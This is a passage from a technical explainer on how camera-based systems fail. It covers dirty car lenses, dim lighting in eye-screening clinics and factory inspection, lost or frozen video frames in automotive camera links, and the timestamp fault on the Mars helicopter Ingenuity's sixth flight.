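One bank of clouds can fill several neighbouring tiles, so real errors are not independent, and false alarms at the higher thresholds would be more common than this. Even 1.1% would mean about 20 false alarms a minute at 30 frames a second, so the car has to judge several frames together.

Yang and colleagues smooth the scores with a running average. For each frame, the new score is (1 − α) times the previous score plus α times the current reading, where α averages about 0.25. This halved the jitter in the scores on the truck videos, but it also adds a delay. After a sudden splash, the score takes eight frames to cover 90% of the change, or about a quarter of a second at 30 frames a second. A small network adjusts α from frame to frame, but a fixed α of 0.25 worked just as well.

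Soiled area alone is also a poor measure of harm. On the truck pictures, it had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the severity levels. Giving transparent dirt less weight than opaque dirt raised the correlation to 0.70. The team's final version weights transparent dirt at 0.15, semi-transparent dirt at 0.5 and opaque dirt at 1, so a water film over 40% of the picture counts for 0.06 and mud over 10% counts for 0.10.

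How much dirt is too much depends on what the driving software can still do. In data from Yang and colleagues, a pedestrian detector found 88.7% of the people in pictures at the lowest severity level, 82.1% at the second and 56.9% at the third. A threshold between the second and third levels would be a reasonable place to start, although the 56.9% figure comes from only 204 pedestrians.

### After the wash

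The detector can check the lens again once the water has run off. If the tiles are now clean, the car can carry on. If they are still flagged, the dirt may have dried on, the lens may be cracked, or the detector may have misclassified something in the scene as dirt. More water will not help in the last two cases, so the system needs a limit on repeated washes. The papers on SoilingNet and TiledSoilingNet report detection scores but not how often a wash clears the lens.

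According to *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026), one ultrasonic system that shakes drops off the lens needs its own power supply and electronics and serves only one camera, while water-repellent sprays keep the lens clear only temporarily.

If the dirt stays, the car can restrict what it does. SoilingNet considers switching everything off at the first spot of dirt impractical, and suggests lowering the confidence of results from the dirty area while still using the rest of the picture. This is easy for older algorithms that process each part of the picture separately. A neural network combines information from across the picture, so dirt in one corner might affect its results elsewhere. In 2019, SoilingNet reported no known studies of this.

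Driving software can also be trained on dirty pictures, but it then risks guessing at what the dirt hides. In *Let's Get Dirty*, a segmentation network trained on clean pictures scored 57% on clean pictures and 35% on painted dirt. One trained on dirty pictures scored 52% on clean pictures and 48% on painted dirt. Part of the improvement came from filling in what lay behind the dirt, because the labels still showed the hidden road and cars. The network can guess that a road continues behind a patch of mud, but not whether a child is standing there. Without a dirt detector, nothing distinguishes such guesses from the network's other results.

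The last step is to hand over to the driver. Ganesh Sistu of Valeo told CVPR Daily, a conference magazine, that a car should switch off automated driving if the lens gets dirty on the road. This helps only if the driver is attentive and gets the warning early enough. That was in doubt in the Tesla crashes in glare and dust that US investigators examined. A driverless car has to clean the lens or stop.

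### Hard cases

A thin, even film is hard to recognise because it has no edge and changes every part of the picture a little. Condensation is the usual example. In Park and colleagues' pictures, it caused widespread blur, and its effect depended less on the distance of the plate than the effect of mud did. The detectors are also weakest on transparent dirt, and annotators would label most films as transparent.

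Fog looks much like such a film. Das and colleagues found that their network mistook clouds and sun glare for opaque dirt, and the SoilingNet team had trouble with motion blur, which looked like transparent dirt. Comparing frames over time can help, because dried mud stays at the same place in the frame while the scene moves past. But distant clouds hardly move in the frame on a straight motorway, and fog can fill the whole view for an hour. Washing the lens is a better test in such cases, though it uses some water.

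Water drops are an exception to the rule that dirt stays in place. They run, merge and blow away, so a running average that suppresses jitter will also respond late to them. Yang and colleagues say the conditions they have not tested include flowing water, snow, ice, mud that suddenly arrives or falls off, and glare at night on a dirty lens.

A lens can also be clean enough for one task and too dirty for another. *Let's Get Dirty* shows a large water drop in front of a bus. The object detector still found the bus, but the segmentation of the road behind the drop was badly wrong. Yang and colleagues give more weight to dirt near the centre of the picture, because the edges of a fisheye picture are distorted and matter less for many tasks. They suggest changing these weights for each task, for instance to emphasise the lower part of the picture when looking for pedestrians. The same splash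 of mud could then disable automatic parking but not another function.

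## Lost and dim lighting: eye clinics and factory inspection

A weak lamp affects the whole picture, unlike mud on a lens, which hides part of it. Testers often imitate a weak lamp by multiplying every pixel of a good picture by a number below 1. The result has the right brightness but almost none of the noise that makes real dark pictures hard to read.

### Noise in dark pictures

Light releases electrons in each cell of an image sensor, and the camera counts them. The count is uncertain for two main reasons. Light arrives as separate particles at random moments, so a cell that collects N electrons on average varies by about √N from one picture to the next (shot noise). The electronics that measure the charge add an error of their own, r, which is the same in bright and dark pictures (read noise). Together they give

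signal-to-noise ratio = N / √(N + r²)

With read noise of r = 5 electrons, a cell that collects 1,000 electrons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,000/√1,025, or about 31. A cell that collects 10 has a ratio of 10/√35, or about 1.7. Suppose a scratch is 10% brighter than the metal around it. In the bright picture the difference is 100 electrons against noise of 32, and the scratch is easy to see. In the dark picture the difference is one electron against noise of 6.

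Multiplying the bright picture by 0.01 shrinks the signal and the noise together, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays at 31. A program that starts by adjusting the brightness would undo most of the darkening and then work normally. If the tester saves the result with the usual 256 levels, only the values 0 to 3 remain, and rounding destroys detail in a way that has little to do with a weak lamp. The test also leaves out the sensor's own noise, which the CV-HAZOP entry for a scene without light lists as the danger.

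*A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) describes a more faithful method:

1. Take a clean picture in raw form, before the image signal processor has changed it.
2. Divide it by a factor between 100 and 300.
3. Generate noise for the few electrons that are left and add it.
4. Multiply by the same factor, which gives a bright but very noisy picture.

The second step reduces a cell with 1,000 electrons to 10. Noise of about 6 then puts most readings between 4 and 16, and the last step multiplies these by 100, to between 400 and 1,600. A tester who wants a dark picture can skip the last step.

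The choice of noise matters more as the light gets weaker. The same study trained networks to clean up dark photographs. When the light was 100 times too weak, a network trained only with simple read noise left about 1.8 times the squared error of one trained on real pairs of dark and bright photographs. When the light was 300 times too weak, it left about 3.4 times the error.

Adding noise to the finished colour picture has the same weakness as painting dead pixels onto it, because the image signal processor would have altered both. *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) criticises earlier simulations for adding noise this way. *Multitask AET with Orthogonal Tangent Regularity for Dark Object Detection* (2022) instead darkens the raw picture and adds the noise first, then applies rounding, white balance, colour conversion and gamma correction.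 Gamma correction brightens dark tones, so the values in a finished picture are not proportional to the light. Halving those values corresponds to cutting the light to about a fifth, so a test that does this and is labelled "50% darker" is much harsher than dimming a lamp to half power.

Some cameras also produce faint horizontal or vertical lines at high amplification, and *Towards a General-Purpose Zero-Shot Synthetic Low-Light Image and Video Pipeline* (2025) simulates these lines. A program that looks for scratches could easily mistake them for defects.

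### How a camera hides a weak lamp

When a lamp weakens, many cameras automatically keep the shutter open longer or raise the gain (the amplification of the signal), so the picture looks as bright as before. The table shows what happens to the signal-to-noise ratio, again with r = 5. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the read noise does not change with the gain.

| Lamp | Camera's reaction | Electrons | Brightness of the picture | Signal-to-noise ratio |
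|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full power | none | 1,000 | normal | 31 |
| Half power | none | 500 | half | 22 |
| Half power | exposure time doubled | 1,000 | normal | 31 |
| Half power | gain doubled | 500 | normal | 22 |
| One hundredth | gain raised 100 times | 10 | normal | 1.7 |

A longer exposure can compensate for dim lighting, but it blurs anything that moves. A part on a conveyor belt running at half a metre per second moves 0.5 mm during a one-millisecond exposure and 1 mm during a two-millisecond exposure. Vision Doctor, a website about industrial cameras, suggests longer exposure or higher gain for ageing lamps, but warns that longer exposure causes blur and higher gain adds noise.

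A monitor that checks only average brightness would therefore pass the last row of the table. It also has to read the camera's exposure time and gain, since a gain that rises slowly over several weeks is a good sign of a dying lamp. When testers dim a real lamp, the program gets noisy or blurred pictures if automatic exposure is on and dark ones if it is off, so the test report should give the setting.

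Completely black pictures, such as those in the Florence driving simulation, are easier to catch than either.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if it isn't caught in time. Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the country had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retina specialists, or one for every 22,500 patients.

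Nurses photograph patients' eyes and specialists elsewhere judge the pictures. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, found that nurses usually emailed normal-looking pictures in batches covering several weeks and got answers a week or two later. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking pictures by instant message and got answers in days, or occasionally hours. Google had developed a program that could find signs of diabetic retinopathy with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory and, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

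A team from Google visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai over eight months. They interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients, while a separate study measured the program's accuracy. The visits could show how a refusal affects a clinic, which a test on stored pictures can't.

The program had learned from high-quality photographs, and Google had set it to reject any picture below a certain quality. In the clinics, where nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting, it rejected more than a fifth of the pictures. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, mentions blurs and dark areas, which can hide the parts of the retina that the program needs to analyze.

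In retinal photography, poor lighting often means a room that is too bright. The camera has its own flash and photographs the retina through the pupil. The pupil narrows in a bright room, so less of the flash gets in and less of the reflection gets out. Unless the nurse uses eye drops to widen the pupil, the retina then looks dark at the edges or all over, even though the flash works perfectly.

Patients whose pictures the program rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses grew frustrated, especially when they thought the rejected picture showed a healthy eye. Some spent time retaking pictures or editing them until the program accepted them. Editing can't do much for a dark picture, because brightening it amplifies the noise along with the signal. The program ran on distant computers,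 so slow internet connections made every attempt take longer. One nurse reported that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

The share of patients affected was probably higher than the share of pictures that failed. If a patient needs one usable picture of each eye and a fifth of all pictures fail at random, 36% of patients have at least one failure (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). Narrow pupils usually affect both eyes, so the true figure would be between 20% and 36%.

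It is harder to say how many of the refusals were false alarms. Some nurses believed that they could read the rejected pictures, but Beede and colleagues found that most nurses could not judge how severe the disease was, so their opinion of a dark picture is weak evidence that it was good enough. In response, the team had eye specialists review the refused pictures together with the patient's records, and the patient travelled only if the specialist saw a reason. This gave scarce specialists back part of their old work.

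The accuracy study that ran alongside, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* by Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The program was 94.7% accurate for retinopathy that threatens sight. The clinics referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), but that number includes people with disease, poor eyesight or unreadable pictures, so it is only an upper limit on the trips that the quality threshold caused. Specialists checked every picture in this trial as a precaution, which a clinic would want to avoid in ordinary use.

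### Refusals in approved devices

Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* lists three systems that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared: LumineticsCore, EyeArt and AEYE-DS. The agency cleared LumineticsCore in 2018 after a trial with 900 patients in primary care practices. The system detected more than mild retinopathy in 87.2% of the patients who had it and correctly ruled it out in 90.7% of the others.

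Devices of this kind also decline to grade poor pictures, and how often they do so depends heavily on who takes the photograph. In a comparison at Temple University in Philadelphia, reported by the medical news service MDedge, 42.5% of retinal pictures taken in primary care were ungradable, against 14.5% in specialist clinics. The specialist clinics employed a photographer trained in eye photography, while the primary care sites used medical assistants. The patients may have differed too, but a gap this large suggests that one clinic's refusal rate is a poor guide to another's.

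The refusals belong next to the accuracy figures because the published accuracy doesn't reflect whether refused patients go on to see a specialist. Suppose that 100 people with the disease come to a clinic where the device refuses 42 of them and misses 13% of the rest. It wrongly clears about 8 people and finds the other 50. If all 42 refused patients see a specialist, the programme misses about 8 people. If half of them never go, it misses about 29.

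Since the Thai study, several programmes have worked on the pictures as well as the software. In an account published in 2025, Stanford Health Care describes the second year of a screening programme in primary care and endocrinology clinics in Northern California, when the team introduced measures to raise the share of pictures that the system could grade. In Britain, researchers tested EyeArt on 30,000 consecutive patients from the national screening programme. By the time Google published *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, its system had screened more than 200,000 patients, in places ranging from cities in the European Union to villages in India. In Thailand, Kongmalai and Opaswattana have since run a randomised trial of another system, DeepEye, to compare its speed and accuracy with conventional screening. The technology has clearly stayed in use despite its trouble with refused pictures,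 but it still needs staff training, retakes and specialist review to make up for what the programs cannot read.

### One dead lamp among several

Factories can control their lighting much better than busy clinics can. An inspection machine often has a cover to keep out daylight and several lamps in fixed positions. The program learns what good parts look like under this light, so it may depend on the light more than anyone intended.

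For example, a part with a small ridge might be lit by four equal lamps, one on each side. Each lamp adds 25 units of brightness, so the flat surface has a brightness of 100. The ridge blocks the east lamp on its west side and the west lamp on its east side, so both sides of the ridge are at 75. If the west lamp fails, the flat surface drops to 75 and the west side of the ridge drops to 50. The east side stays at 75, the same as the flat surface, so its shadow disappears. The west shadow goes from 25% darker than the flat surface to 33% darker.

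Raising the gain brings the flat surface back to 100 but cannot restore the missing shadow or soften the other one. The program could mistake the deeper shadow for a defect and reject good parts.

A lost reflection can cause the opposite mistake. A scratch on polished metal is often visible only because its edge reflects light from one particular lamp into the camera. When that lamp fails, the scratch stays dark and the machine passes the part. Multiplying the picture by 0.75 would reproduce neither effect, because it changes every pixel by the same factor. A tester can reproduce both by switching off the lamps one at a time, which takes only a few minutes of production time.

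Lamps can also dim without failing. Quality Magazine reports measurements of industrial LED lamps that lost around 40% of their brightness as they heated up from 25 °C to 90 °C. An engineer who sets up the machine while the lamps are cold may never see this. If a pixel's signal drops by that much, from 1,000 electrons to 600, its signal-to-noise ratio falls from 31 to 24. Most programs should still work at that level, but one that uses a fixed brightness threshold may not.

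### MVTec AD 2: inspection in unfamiliar light

The best public evidence on how inspection programs handle changes in lighting comes from MVTec, a German maker of industrial vision software. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 8,000 pictures of eight kinds of product, including drink cans, fabric, rice and glass vials. The programs are trained only on pictures of good parts and must then mark anything that looks abnormal. This matches factory practice, where good parts are plentiful and defects are rare and varied.

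Each scene appears in at least four kinds of light: regular, underexposed, overexposed and with additional light sources. According to MVTec, one hidden test set uses the regular light, and a second shows the same scenes in varied light. The company keeps the correct answers on its server so developers can't tune their programs to them. Because the pictures are real photographs, the underexposed ones contain real noise.

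The scores below are F1 scores in percent, calculated pixel by pixel:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision and recall mean the same as for the car detectors in the Florence study, but are calculated from pixels instead of cars. A program with 80% precision and 40% recall scores 53%. The results come from *SuperAD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026).

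| Method | Regular light | Varied light | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7 | 3.4 | 8% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4 | 8.0 | 48% |
| MSFlow | 21.8 | 9.0 | 59% |
| SuperAD (2025) | 47.8 | 43.2 | 10% |
| RoBiS (2025) | 51.0 | 46.5 | 9% |
| ISVL (2025) | 53.8 | 51.4 | 4% |
| SuperADD (2026) | 57.4 | 54.4 | 5% |

The older methods, EfficientAD and MSFlow, lost about half their score or more. The four newer ones lost a tenth or less, a large improvement in little more than a year. The set with varied light also contains some pictures in familiar light, so the loss in unfamiliar light alone is probably larger.

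PatchCore's tiny score is partly due to where it sets the threshold between normal and abnormal. *Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) reports that PatchCore reaches 41.9% in regular light and 35.8% in varied light on AU-PRO, a measure that averages over many thresholds. PatchCore can often tell which areas look most unusual, but its threshold is badly set. A lamp fault can cause the same problem by making every part look a little unusual, so that a threshold chosen under good light may reject them all.

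SuperADD's score on cans fell from 11.6% in regular light to 0.4% in varied light, a near-total failure that the averages hide. Its score for rice stayed at 74%. The cans' shininess probably doesn't explain the drop by itself, because sheet metal is shiny too and its score barely fell. The defects on the cans are also extremely fine, and Roming and colleagues describe some in the public test set as barely visible to people. Small changes in reflection may be enough to hide them.

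SuperADD compares each patch of a picture with a stored collection of patches from good parts. To prepare for changes in light, it multiplied the brightness of its training pictures by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2. *RoBiS* (2025) altered the exposure in half of its training pictures. Software darkening of this kind imitates a failed lamp poorly, though it may be good enough for mild changes that affect the whole picture. SuperADD also changed several other things, including the network that describes the patches, so its scores don't show how much the brightness factors helped.

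Liang and Osorio Rivera tested another method, INP-Former, under each kind of lighting separately. With the method's default settings, underexposure lowered its AU-PRO by 4.7 points, and overexposure changed it by less than one. Two of the altered light arrangements lowered it by 9.3 and 5.9 points. This fits the idea that shifted shadows and reflections do more harm than a darker picture, although a second version of the method showed a smaller and less consistent difference. Each comparison used 15 defective and 4 to 12 good pictures per product.

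The program was weak even in regular light. Liang and Osorio Rivera also measured how often it scored a defective part higher than a good one. The rate was 63% over the whole public test set, where guessing would give 50%. The same method reaches 99.7% on MVTec's older, easier benchmark.

Like the Florence detectors, these methods cannot flag a picture as unusable, and the score gives them no credit for declining to judge one. MVTec AD 2 therefore measures how well they compensate for changed lighting, and every drop in score in the table occurred without a warning.

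### Checking the light before judging a part

A factory can catch most lamp faults by mounting one or more patches of known, even brightness, such as white ceramic, in the camera's view and measuring them before the machine inspects a part.

Suppose the machine has four patches, one beside each lamp. Each patch gets 70% of its light from its own lamp and 10% from each of the others, and reads 200 when everything works. The machine stops if any reading leaves the range from 170 to 230. If one lamp fails, the patch beside it drops to 60 and the other three to 180, so the out-of-range patch shows the technician which lamp to replace. If all four drop to 120, the cause is more likely heat, the power supply or the camera.

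Automatic exposure would hide the second case by bringing all four patches back to 200, but it can't hide the first, because the patch beside the dead lamp stays at a third of the brightness of the others. Locking exposure and gain during the check is safest. The patches also reveal noise. Each has an even surface, so any spread among its pixel values comes mainly from the sensor. With the numbers used earlier, the spread is about 3% of the signal at 1,000 electrons and about 59% at 10.

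The limits should be wide enough that random variation rarely stops the line. A machine that checks one part a second takes 28,800 readings in an eight-hour shift. If the limits are three standard deviations from the normal reading, random variation alone would stop the line about 78 times per shift for each patch. At five standard deviations, it would do so about once in 60 shifts. Averaging the pixels in a patch reduces the random variation in its readings, so limits of five standard deviations can still catch a loss of 15%.

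Dust on a patch lowers its reading just as a weak lamp does, which causes a false alarm but doesn't let bad parts through. Lighting changes between the patches are more dangerous because the patches don't detect them. For example, a lamp knocked to a different angle might light all the patches normally and still cast a new reflection on the product.

The European Patent Office's *Apparatus and Methods of Detecting Defects in Machine Vision Systems* (2023) describes a machine that moves a reflective tool through the camera's field of view and photographs it in different places, which covers areas that fixed patches miss. Doing this between every two parts would probably slow the line down. If the machine does it once an hour and one part passes each second, a fault could affect up to 3,600 parts before anyone knows, and the factory would have to inspect them again.

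### Who pays for the missing light

Poor lighting caused different failures in the eye-screening and inspection programs. The clinics' system rejected dark pictures instead of guessing at a diagnosis, but this meant extra trips for patients and extra work for nurses. An inspection program of the kind tested on MVTec AD 2 would keep sorting parts in poor light. It might scrap good parts, which a manager would notice fairly soon, or pass bad ones, which could go unnoticed until a customer complains.

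Lighting faults are easier to fix in a factory, which controls its lamps and can stop the belt for a minute. A clinic could photograph a model eye every morning to detect a weak flash, but this check would miss the effect of a ceiling light left on, which narrows a patient's pupils but not the model's. To catch this problem, the clinic needs a warning while the patient is still in the chair, so the nurse can darken the room and try again.

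## Lost, late and frozen frames: General Motors' fault injector and the Mars helicopter

A video can be faulty even when every frame is sharp and well lit. Frames can be lost between the sensor and the program, or arrive late, out of order or twice. A program that examines one frame at a time cannot detect these faults.

In 2025 Toyota recalled some Toyota, Lexus and Subaru Solterra vehicles from model years 2022 to 2026 because the rear-view picture could freeze or go blank in reverse. NHTSA (2025), the US road safety regulator, attributes the problem to a software error. WardsAuto, a trade publication, reports that the picture could freeze for nearly two seconds if the driver shifted into reverse shortly after starting the car. A car reversing at 5 km/h covers about 2.8 m in that time, while the screen shows the space behind it as it was when the picture froze.

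### How a camera link carries a frame

Many cameras send their pictures over a link called MIPI CSI-2, a standard published by the MIPI Alliance, an industry group. The camera breaks each frame into packets, in an order that Texas Instruments' *MIPI CSI-2 Frame Break Down* (2026) describes:

1. A short packet of 32 bits marks the start of the frame.
2. A long packet carries the first line of the picture. It has a 32-bit header, the pixel values and a 16-bit footer.
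3. Each further line gets a long packet of its own.
4. Another short packet marks the end of the frame.

For a camera with 1,920 × 1,080 pixels and 12 bits per pixel, each line takes up 2,880 bytes, and a frame needs 1,080 long packets and two short ones.

The header gives the type of data and the number of bytes in the packet. Without that number, the receiver cannot find where the packet ends, so the header also contains an error-correcting code. According to NI, a maker of test equipment, the code can correct one wrong bit and detect two. Each single wrong bit produces a distinct error pattern, so the receiver can identify the bit and flip it back. Two wrong bits produce a pattern that matches no single bit, so the receiver can detect the damage but cannot repair it.

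The footer helps the receiver detect corrupted pixel values. It holds a checksum, a number that the camera calculates from all the data in the line. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. A randomly scrambled line would match by chance about once in 65,536 cases.

The next table combines these checks with the reactions of a ready-made receiver circuit, which AMD's *MIPI CSI-2 Receiver Subsystem Product Guide* (2025) documents.

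| Fault | What reveals it | Reaction of AMD's receiver |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong bit in a header | Error-correcting code | Corrects the bit and carries on |
| Two wrong bits in a header | Error-correcting code | Reports an error and drops the packet |
| Wrong pixel values | Checksum of the line | Reports an error but passes the pixels on |
| End marker without a start marker | Frame markers | Reports an error |
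| A whole frame missing, markers included | Frame number, if the camera counts | No error flag |
| Same frame sent twice | Frame number, if it repeats too | No error flag |

Programmers can easily miss the fault in the third row. The receiver detects the damaged pixels but still passes them to the program, and the only warning is a flag in the receiver's status register. If no software reads the flag, the failure can be silent even though the hardware detected the fault. Headers with three or more wrong bits can also be accepted, because the damage may look like a different single-bit error. The receiver then flips the wrong bit and may expect more bytes than the packet contains.

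Checksums cannot reveal a frame that never arrives. The frame-start packet has room for a 16-bit frame number, but Microchip's *Synchronization Short Packet Demux* explains that a camera may leave it at 0 or restart the count after a few frames, even as 1, 2, 1, 2. With a count of two, a lost frame and a repeated frame both make the same number appear twice in a row, and losing two consecutive frames doesn't change the sequence at all. A camera that used all 16 bits would restart its count only every 36 minutes at 30 frames a second.

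The MIPI Alliance later added stronger checks for cars. Its *MIPI CSE Adds Functional Safety to Automotive Image Sensor Data Streams* describes a 32-bit checksum, a frame counter that the checksum also protects, and a message counter that shows when the link has stopped or become stuck. The alliance also offers test data for engineers who build these functions.

### General Motors' virtual camera

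Engineers need to test all of these checks, but a healthy camera produces few of the faults they need. Most real sensors cannot produce a frozen frame or a shortened packet on demand (Rai, 2026, *How GM “breaks” camera streams on purpose to help build safer vehicles*). Electrical faults may appear only at a certain temperature, vibration level or moment in the start-up sequence. General Motors' engineers therefore used to wait for a test vehicle to run into the right conditions, stress the equipment in a climate chamber, or handle the cables until something went wrong. This can be slow, as in the case behind Toyota's recall. Toyota began reviewing its software in April 2024 after reports from the field, and was still working out the exact trigger the following year.

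General Motors' device takes the place of the camera. It runs on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, and connects to the car's central computer as a production camera would. A test works like this:

1. The computer under test sends the device a command that names a fault.
2. The device generates a video test pattern and packs it into valid CSI-2 packets.
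3. A separate module on the chip changes the chosen packets as they leave, within the same clock cycle, so the fault adds no delay of its own.
4. The computer receives the faulty stream, and the engineers watch how its hardware and software react.

The device can damage the header code or the checksum, leave out the markers at the end of a line or frame, drop lines or cut them short, change pixels, and freeze the picture. An additional circuit board imitates a broken wire, a short circuit or electrical noise. Engineers can repeat any of these faults at the same frame number, or have the device make random errors to look for weaknesses that nobody thought of (fuzz testing).

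The module can also calculate a correct header code or checksum for a packet it has changed, so that faults such as wrong pixels get past the receiver and reach the software behind it. A packet with a bad checksum would test only the receiver's error checking.

According to Rai, engineers use the device to check that the fault-diagnosis code works and to trace a fault from the receiving chip to the camera software. For example, a test could corrupt one line of frame 500 and check whether the software reports the fault, discards the frame, and returns to normal at frame 501.

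Rai reports large savings in time and cost but gives no figures for them or for the number of software errors found. The device sends generated patterns that contain no roads or pedestrians, so tests with it can show whether the software detects a broken stream, but not how a pedestrian detector would respond to the same fault.

### A frozen frame with a valid checksum

If a camera sends the same picture again, every line still matches its checksum. In *TDA3MV*, a thread on Texas Instruments' support forum, an engineer called Milan needed to detect such repeats because a customer had asked for this as a safety feature. He first thought of comparing checksums, but each one usually covers only one line. Texas Instruments staff suggested using a circuit on the chip to calculate a signature for the whole frame, or for part of it to save time. Milan considered both options too demanding and chose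 to use the frame counter that his sensor writes into the picture data.

A counter helps detect a stuck picture only if the picture gets stuck after the counter is attached. Software may also timestamp a picture when passing it on, so an old picture gets a new time. The table shows three simple cases.

| Where the picture gets stuck | Sensor's frame counter | Timestamp added on passing it on |
|---|---|---|
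| The sensor resends old pixels but keeps counting | advances | advances |
| Software reads the same old picture from memory again | repeats | advances |
| The program that passes on pictures stops | no new value | no new value |

*ZED X camera publishes frozen (stale) image frames indefinitely*, a thread on a camera maker's support forum, describes a freeze of this kind on a road roller. One of the roller's two cameras kept delivering the same picture at the normal rate and with advancing timestamps, and the diagnostics showed nothing unusual. The object detector kept publishing empty lists of detected objects although people were standing in front of the camera. Those lists may have been correct for the frozen picture. The freeze happened several times and lasted until somebody restarted the software.

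A staff member replied that a stuck camera normally stops updating its timestamps, which reveals the fault. Here the timestamps had kept advancing, so only analyzing the images could detect it. No one in the forum thread established the cause, though the user mentioned the roller's strong vibration.

The simplest such analysis uses noise. Even if nothing in a scene moves, shot noise and read noise make two real pictures differ. *Frozen image detection (2023)*, a US patent, describes comparing the value of a pixel at a fixed place in two frames and treating the video as frozen if the values are the same. If a healthy pixel keeps its value 30% of the time, checking only that pixel would raise a false alarm every few frames. With 100 such pixels and independent noise, the chance that all of them keep their values is 0.3¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁵², so a 100-pixel check, which takes little compute,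 would almost never raise a false alarm.

The check for frozen frames goes wrong when there is no noise to compare. In a completely overexposed picture, every pixel is at its maximum value, and strong video compression can smooth the noise away. A generated test pattern that doesn't move is also identical from frame to frame, so it would set off the check on good frames unless the tester added noise.

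### The sixth flight of Ingenuity

NASA's small helicopter Ingenuity flew on Mars from 2021 to 2024. Signals from Earth take minutes to arrive, so it had to fly by itself. A motion sensor measured its acceleration and rotation, and the software added these up to estimate its position and motion. Small errors grow quickly. If the sensor reads 0.05 m/s² too high, the estimated position is off by 10 cm after two seconds and by 90 m after a minute.

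A downward-looking camera corrected the estimate 30 times a second. Håvard Grip, the helicopter's chief pilot, explains the method in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*. The software used each picture's timestamp to predict where rocks and ripples from earlier pictures should appear, then compared this with where they did appear. It treated any difference as an error in its estimate and corrected the position, speed and tilt. The flight controls, which adjusted the rotors 500 times a second, then reacted to the new estimate.

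On 22 May 2021 Ingenuity was on its sixth flight, at a height of 10 m and a speed of 4 m/s. After about 54 seconds, one picture was lost on its way from the camera to the navigation software, and every later picture came with a wrong timestamp. A simplified example shows how one loss can do this. Suppose the camera takes pictures at 0, 33, 67 and 100 milliseconds, and the software keeps the pictures in one list and the times in another. If the second picture disappears but its time stays, the picture taken at 67 ms gets the time 33, the next one gets 67, and every later picture is also labelled about 33 ms too early.

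At 4 m/s the craft moves 13 cm in 33 ms, so the rocks in the next picture would be 13 cm from their predicted positions. The software would then wrongly adjust an accurate estimate, and the craft would tilt in response. Tilting adds to the error, because a craft 10 m up that tilts at 20° per second turns by 0.67° in 33 ms, which moves the ground in its view by another 12 cm and causes the next false correction. Grip calls these "phantom errors". Ingenuity swung back and forth for the rest of the route, at times by more than 20°, and its power use spiked.

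The lost picture itself did little harm. The pictures after it were sound, and if they had been just as late but correctly timestamped, the software could have compared each one with its estimate for the correct moment.

Ingenuity did have a response to missing pictures. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed with the Real-time Mode-aware Dataflow* (Roumage, Azaiez and colleagues, 2025) describes an emergency mode in which the craft switches off the camera and lands as soon as possible. It starts after 50 results in a row, or about 1.7 seconds' worth, fail to arrive from the vision software. On the sixth flight only one picture was missing, so a counter like this would not have triggered that mode.

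### What let the helicopter land

Ingenuity landed about 5 m from its target. Grip attributes the safe landing partly to the controls, which the team had designed to stay stable despite large errors, including errors in timing. Earlier flights had never needed all of this margin. The rotors, motors and batteries could also deliver the extra power that the swings demanded.

The craft also flew by its motion sensor alone near the ground, where the rotors can raise dust. NASA's *What We’re Learning About Ingenuity’s Flight Control and Aerodynamic Performance* gives the height limit as 1 m, which the craft passed about two seconds after take-off and about one second before landing. The sensor's errors have little time to grow in that time.

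Dust was only part of the reason for landing without the camera. Ingenuity detected the ground by a sudden drop of at least 25 cm/s in its rate of descent, and then cut its lift. A camera correction could change the estimated speed abruptly and look like a touchdown while the helicopter was still in the air. Without the camera, the estimate stayed smooth. The rule had seemed overcautious on the first flights, when dust did not obscure the camera. On the sixth flight, ignoring the camera removed the source of the false corrections, and the helicopter stopped swinging, levelled out and landed at the planned speed.

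In NASA's *Flight 8 Success, Software Updates, and Next Steps* (2021), the team suspects that taking 13-megapixel colour pictures with another camera overloaded the processor. Roumage and colleagues propose a more detailed explanation, in which one processing step takes too long and a later picture overtakes the delayed one, which the software then discards. They had to assume several details of the software, but the two explanations are compatible, since a busy processor could have caused the delay.

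The team took no colour pictures on flights 7 and 8, then prepared an update to detect and correct timestamps that did not match their pictures. On flight 53, in July 2023, more pictures were lost than the update could handle. *NASA’s Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Flies Again After Unscheduled Landing* (2023), from JPL, the NASA laboratory that built the helicopter, reports that this time the craft landed by itself after 74 of the planned 136 seconds. It also says that several pictures were lost on the sixth flight, whereas Grip's account mentions only one.

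NASA thinks the accident that ended the mission in January 2024 most likely happened because the ground had too little texture for the camera to track, a problem that correct timing would not have fixed.

### Faults that need time to show

A test on single pictures would have missed the fault of the sixth flight, because each picture was good. Replaying a recording of an earlier flight would have shown the false corrections but not the swings, because recorded pictures do not change with steering. To reproduce the swings, the tester needs a simulator or a real vehicle.

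The fault also has to last long enough. Suppose a controller removes a deviation x at a rate proportional to its size, but sees the deviation only after a delay τ:

rate of change of x at time t = −k · x(t − τ)

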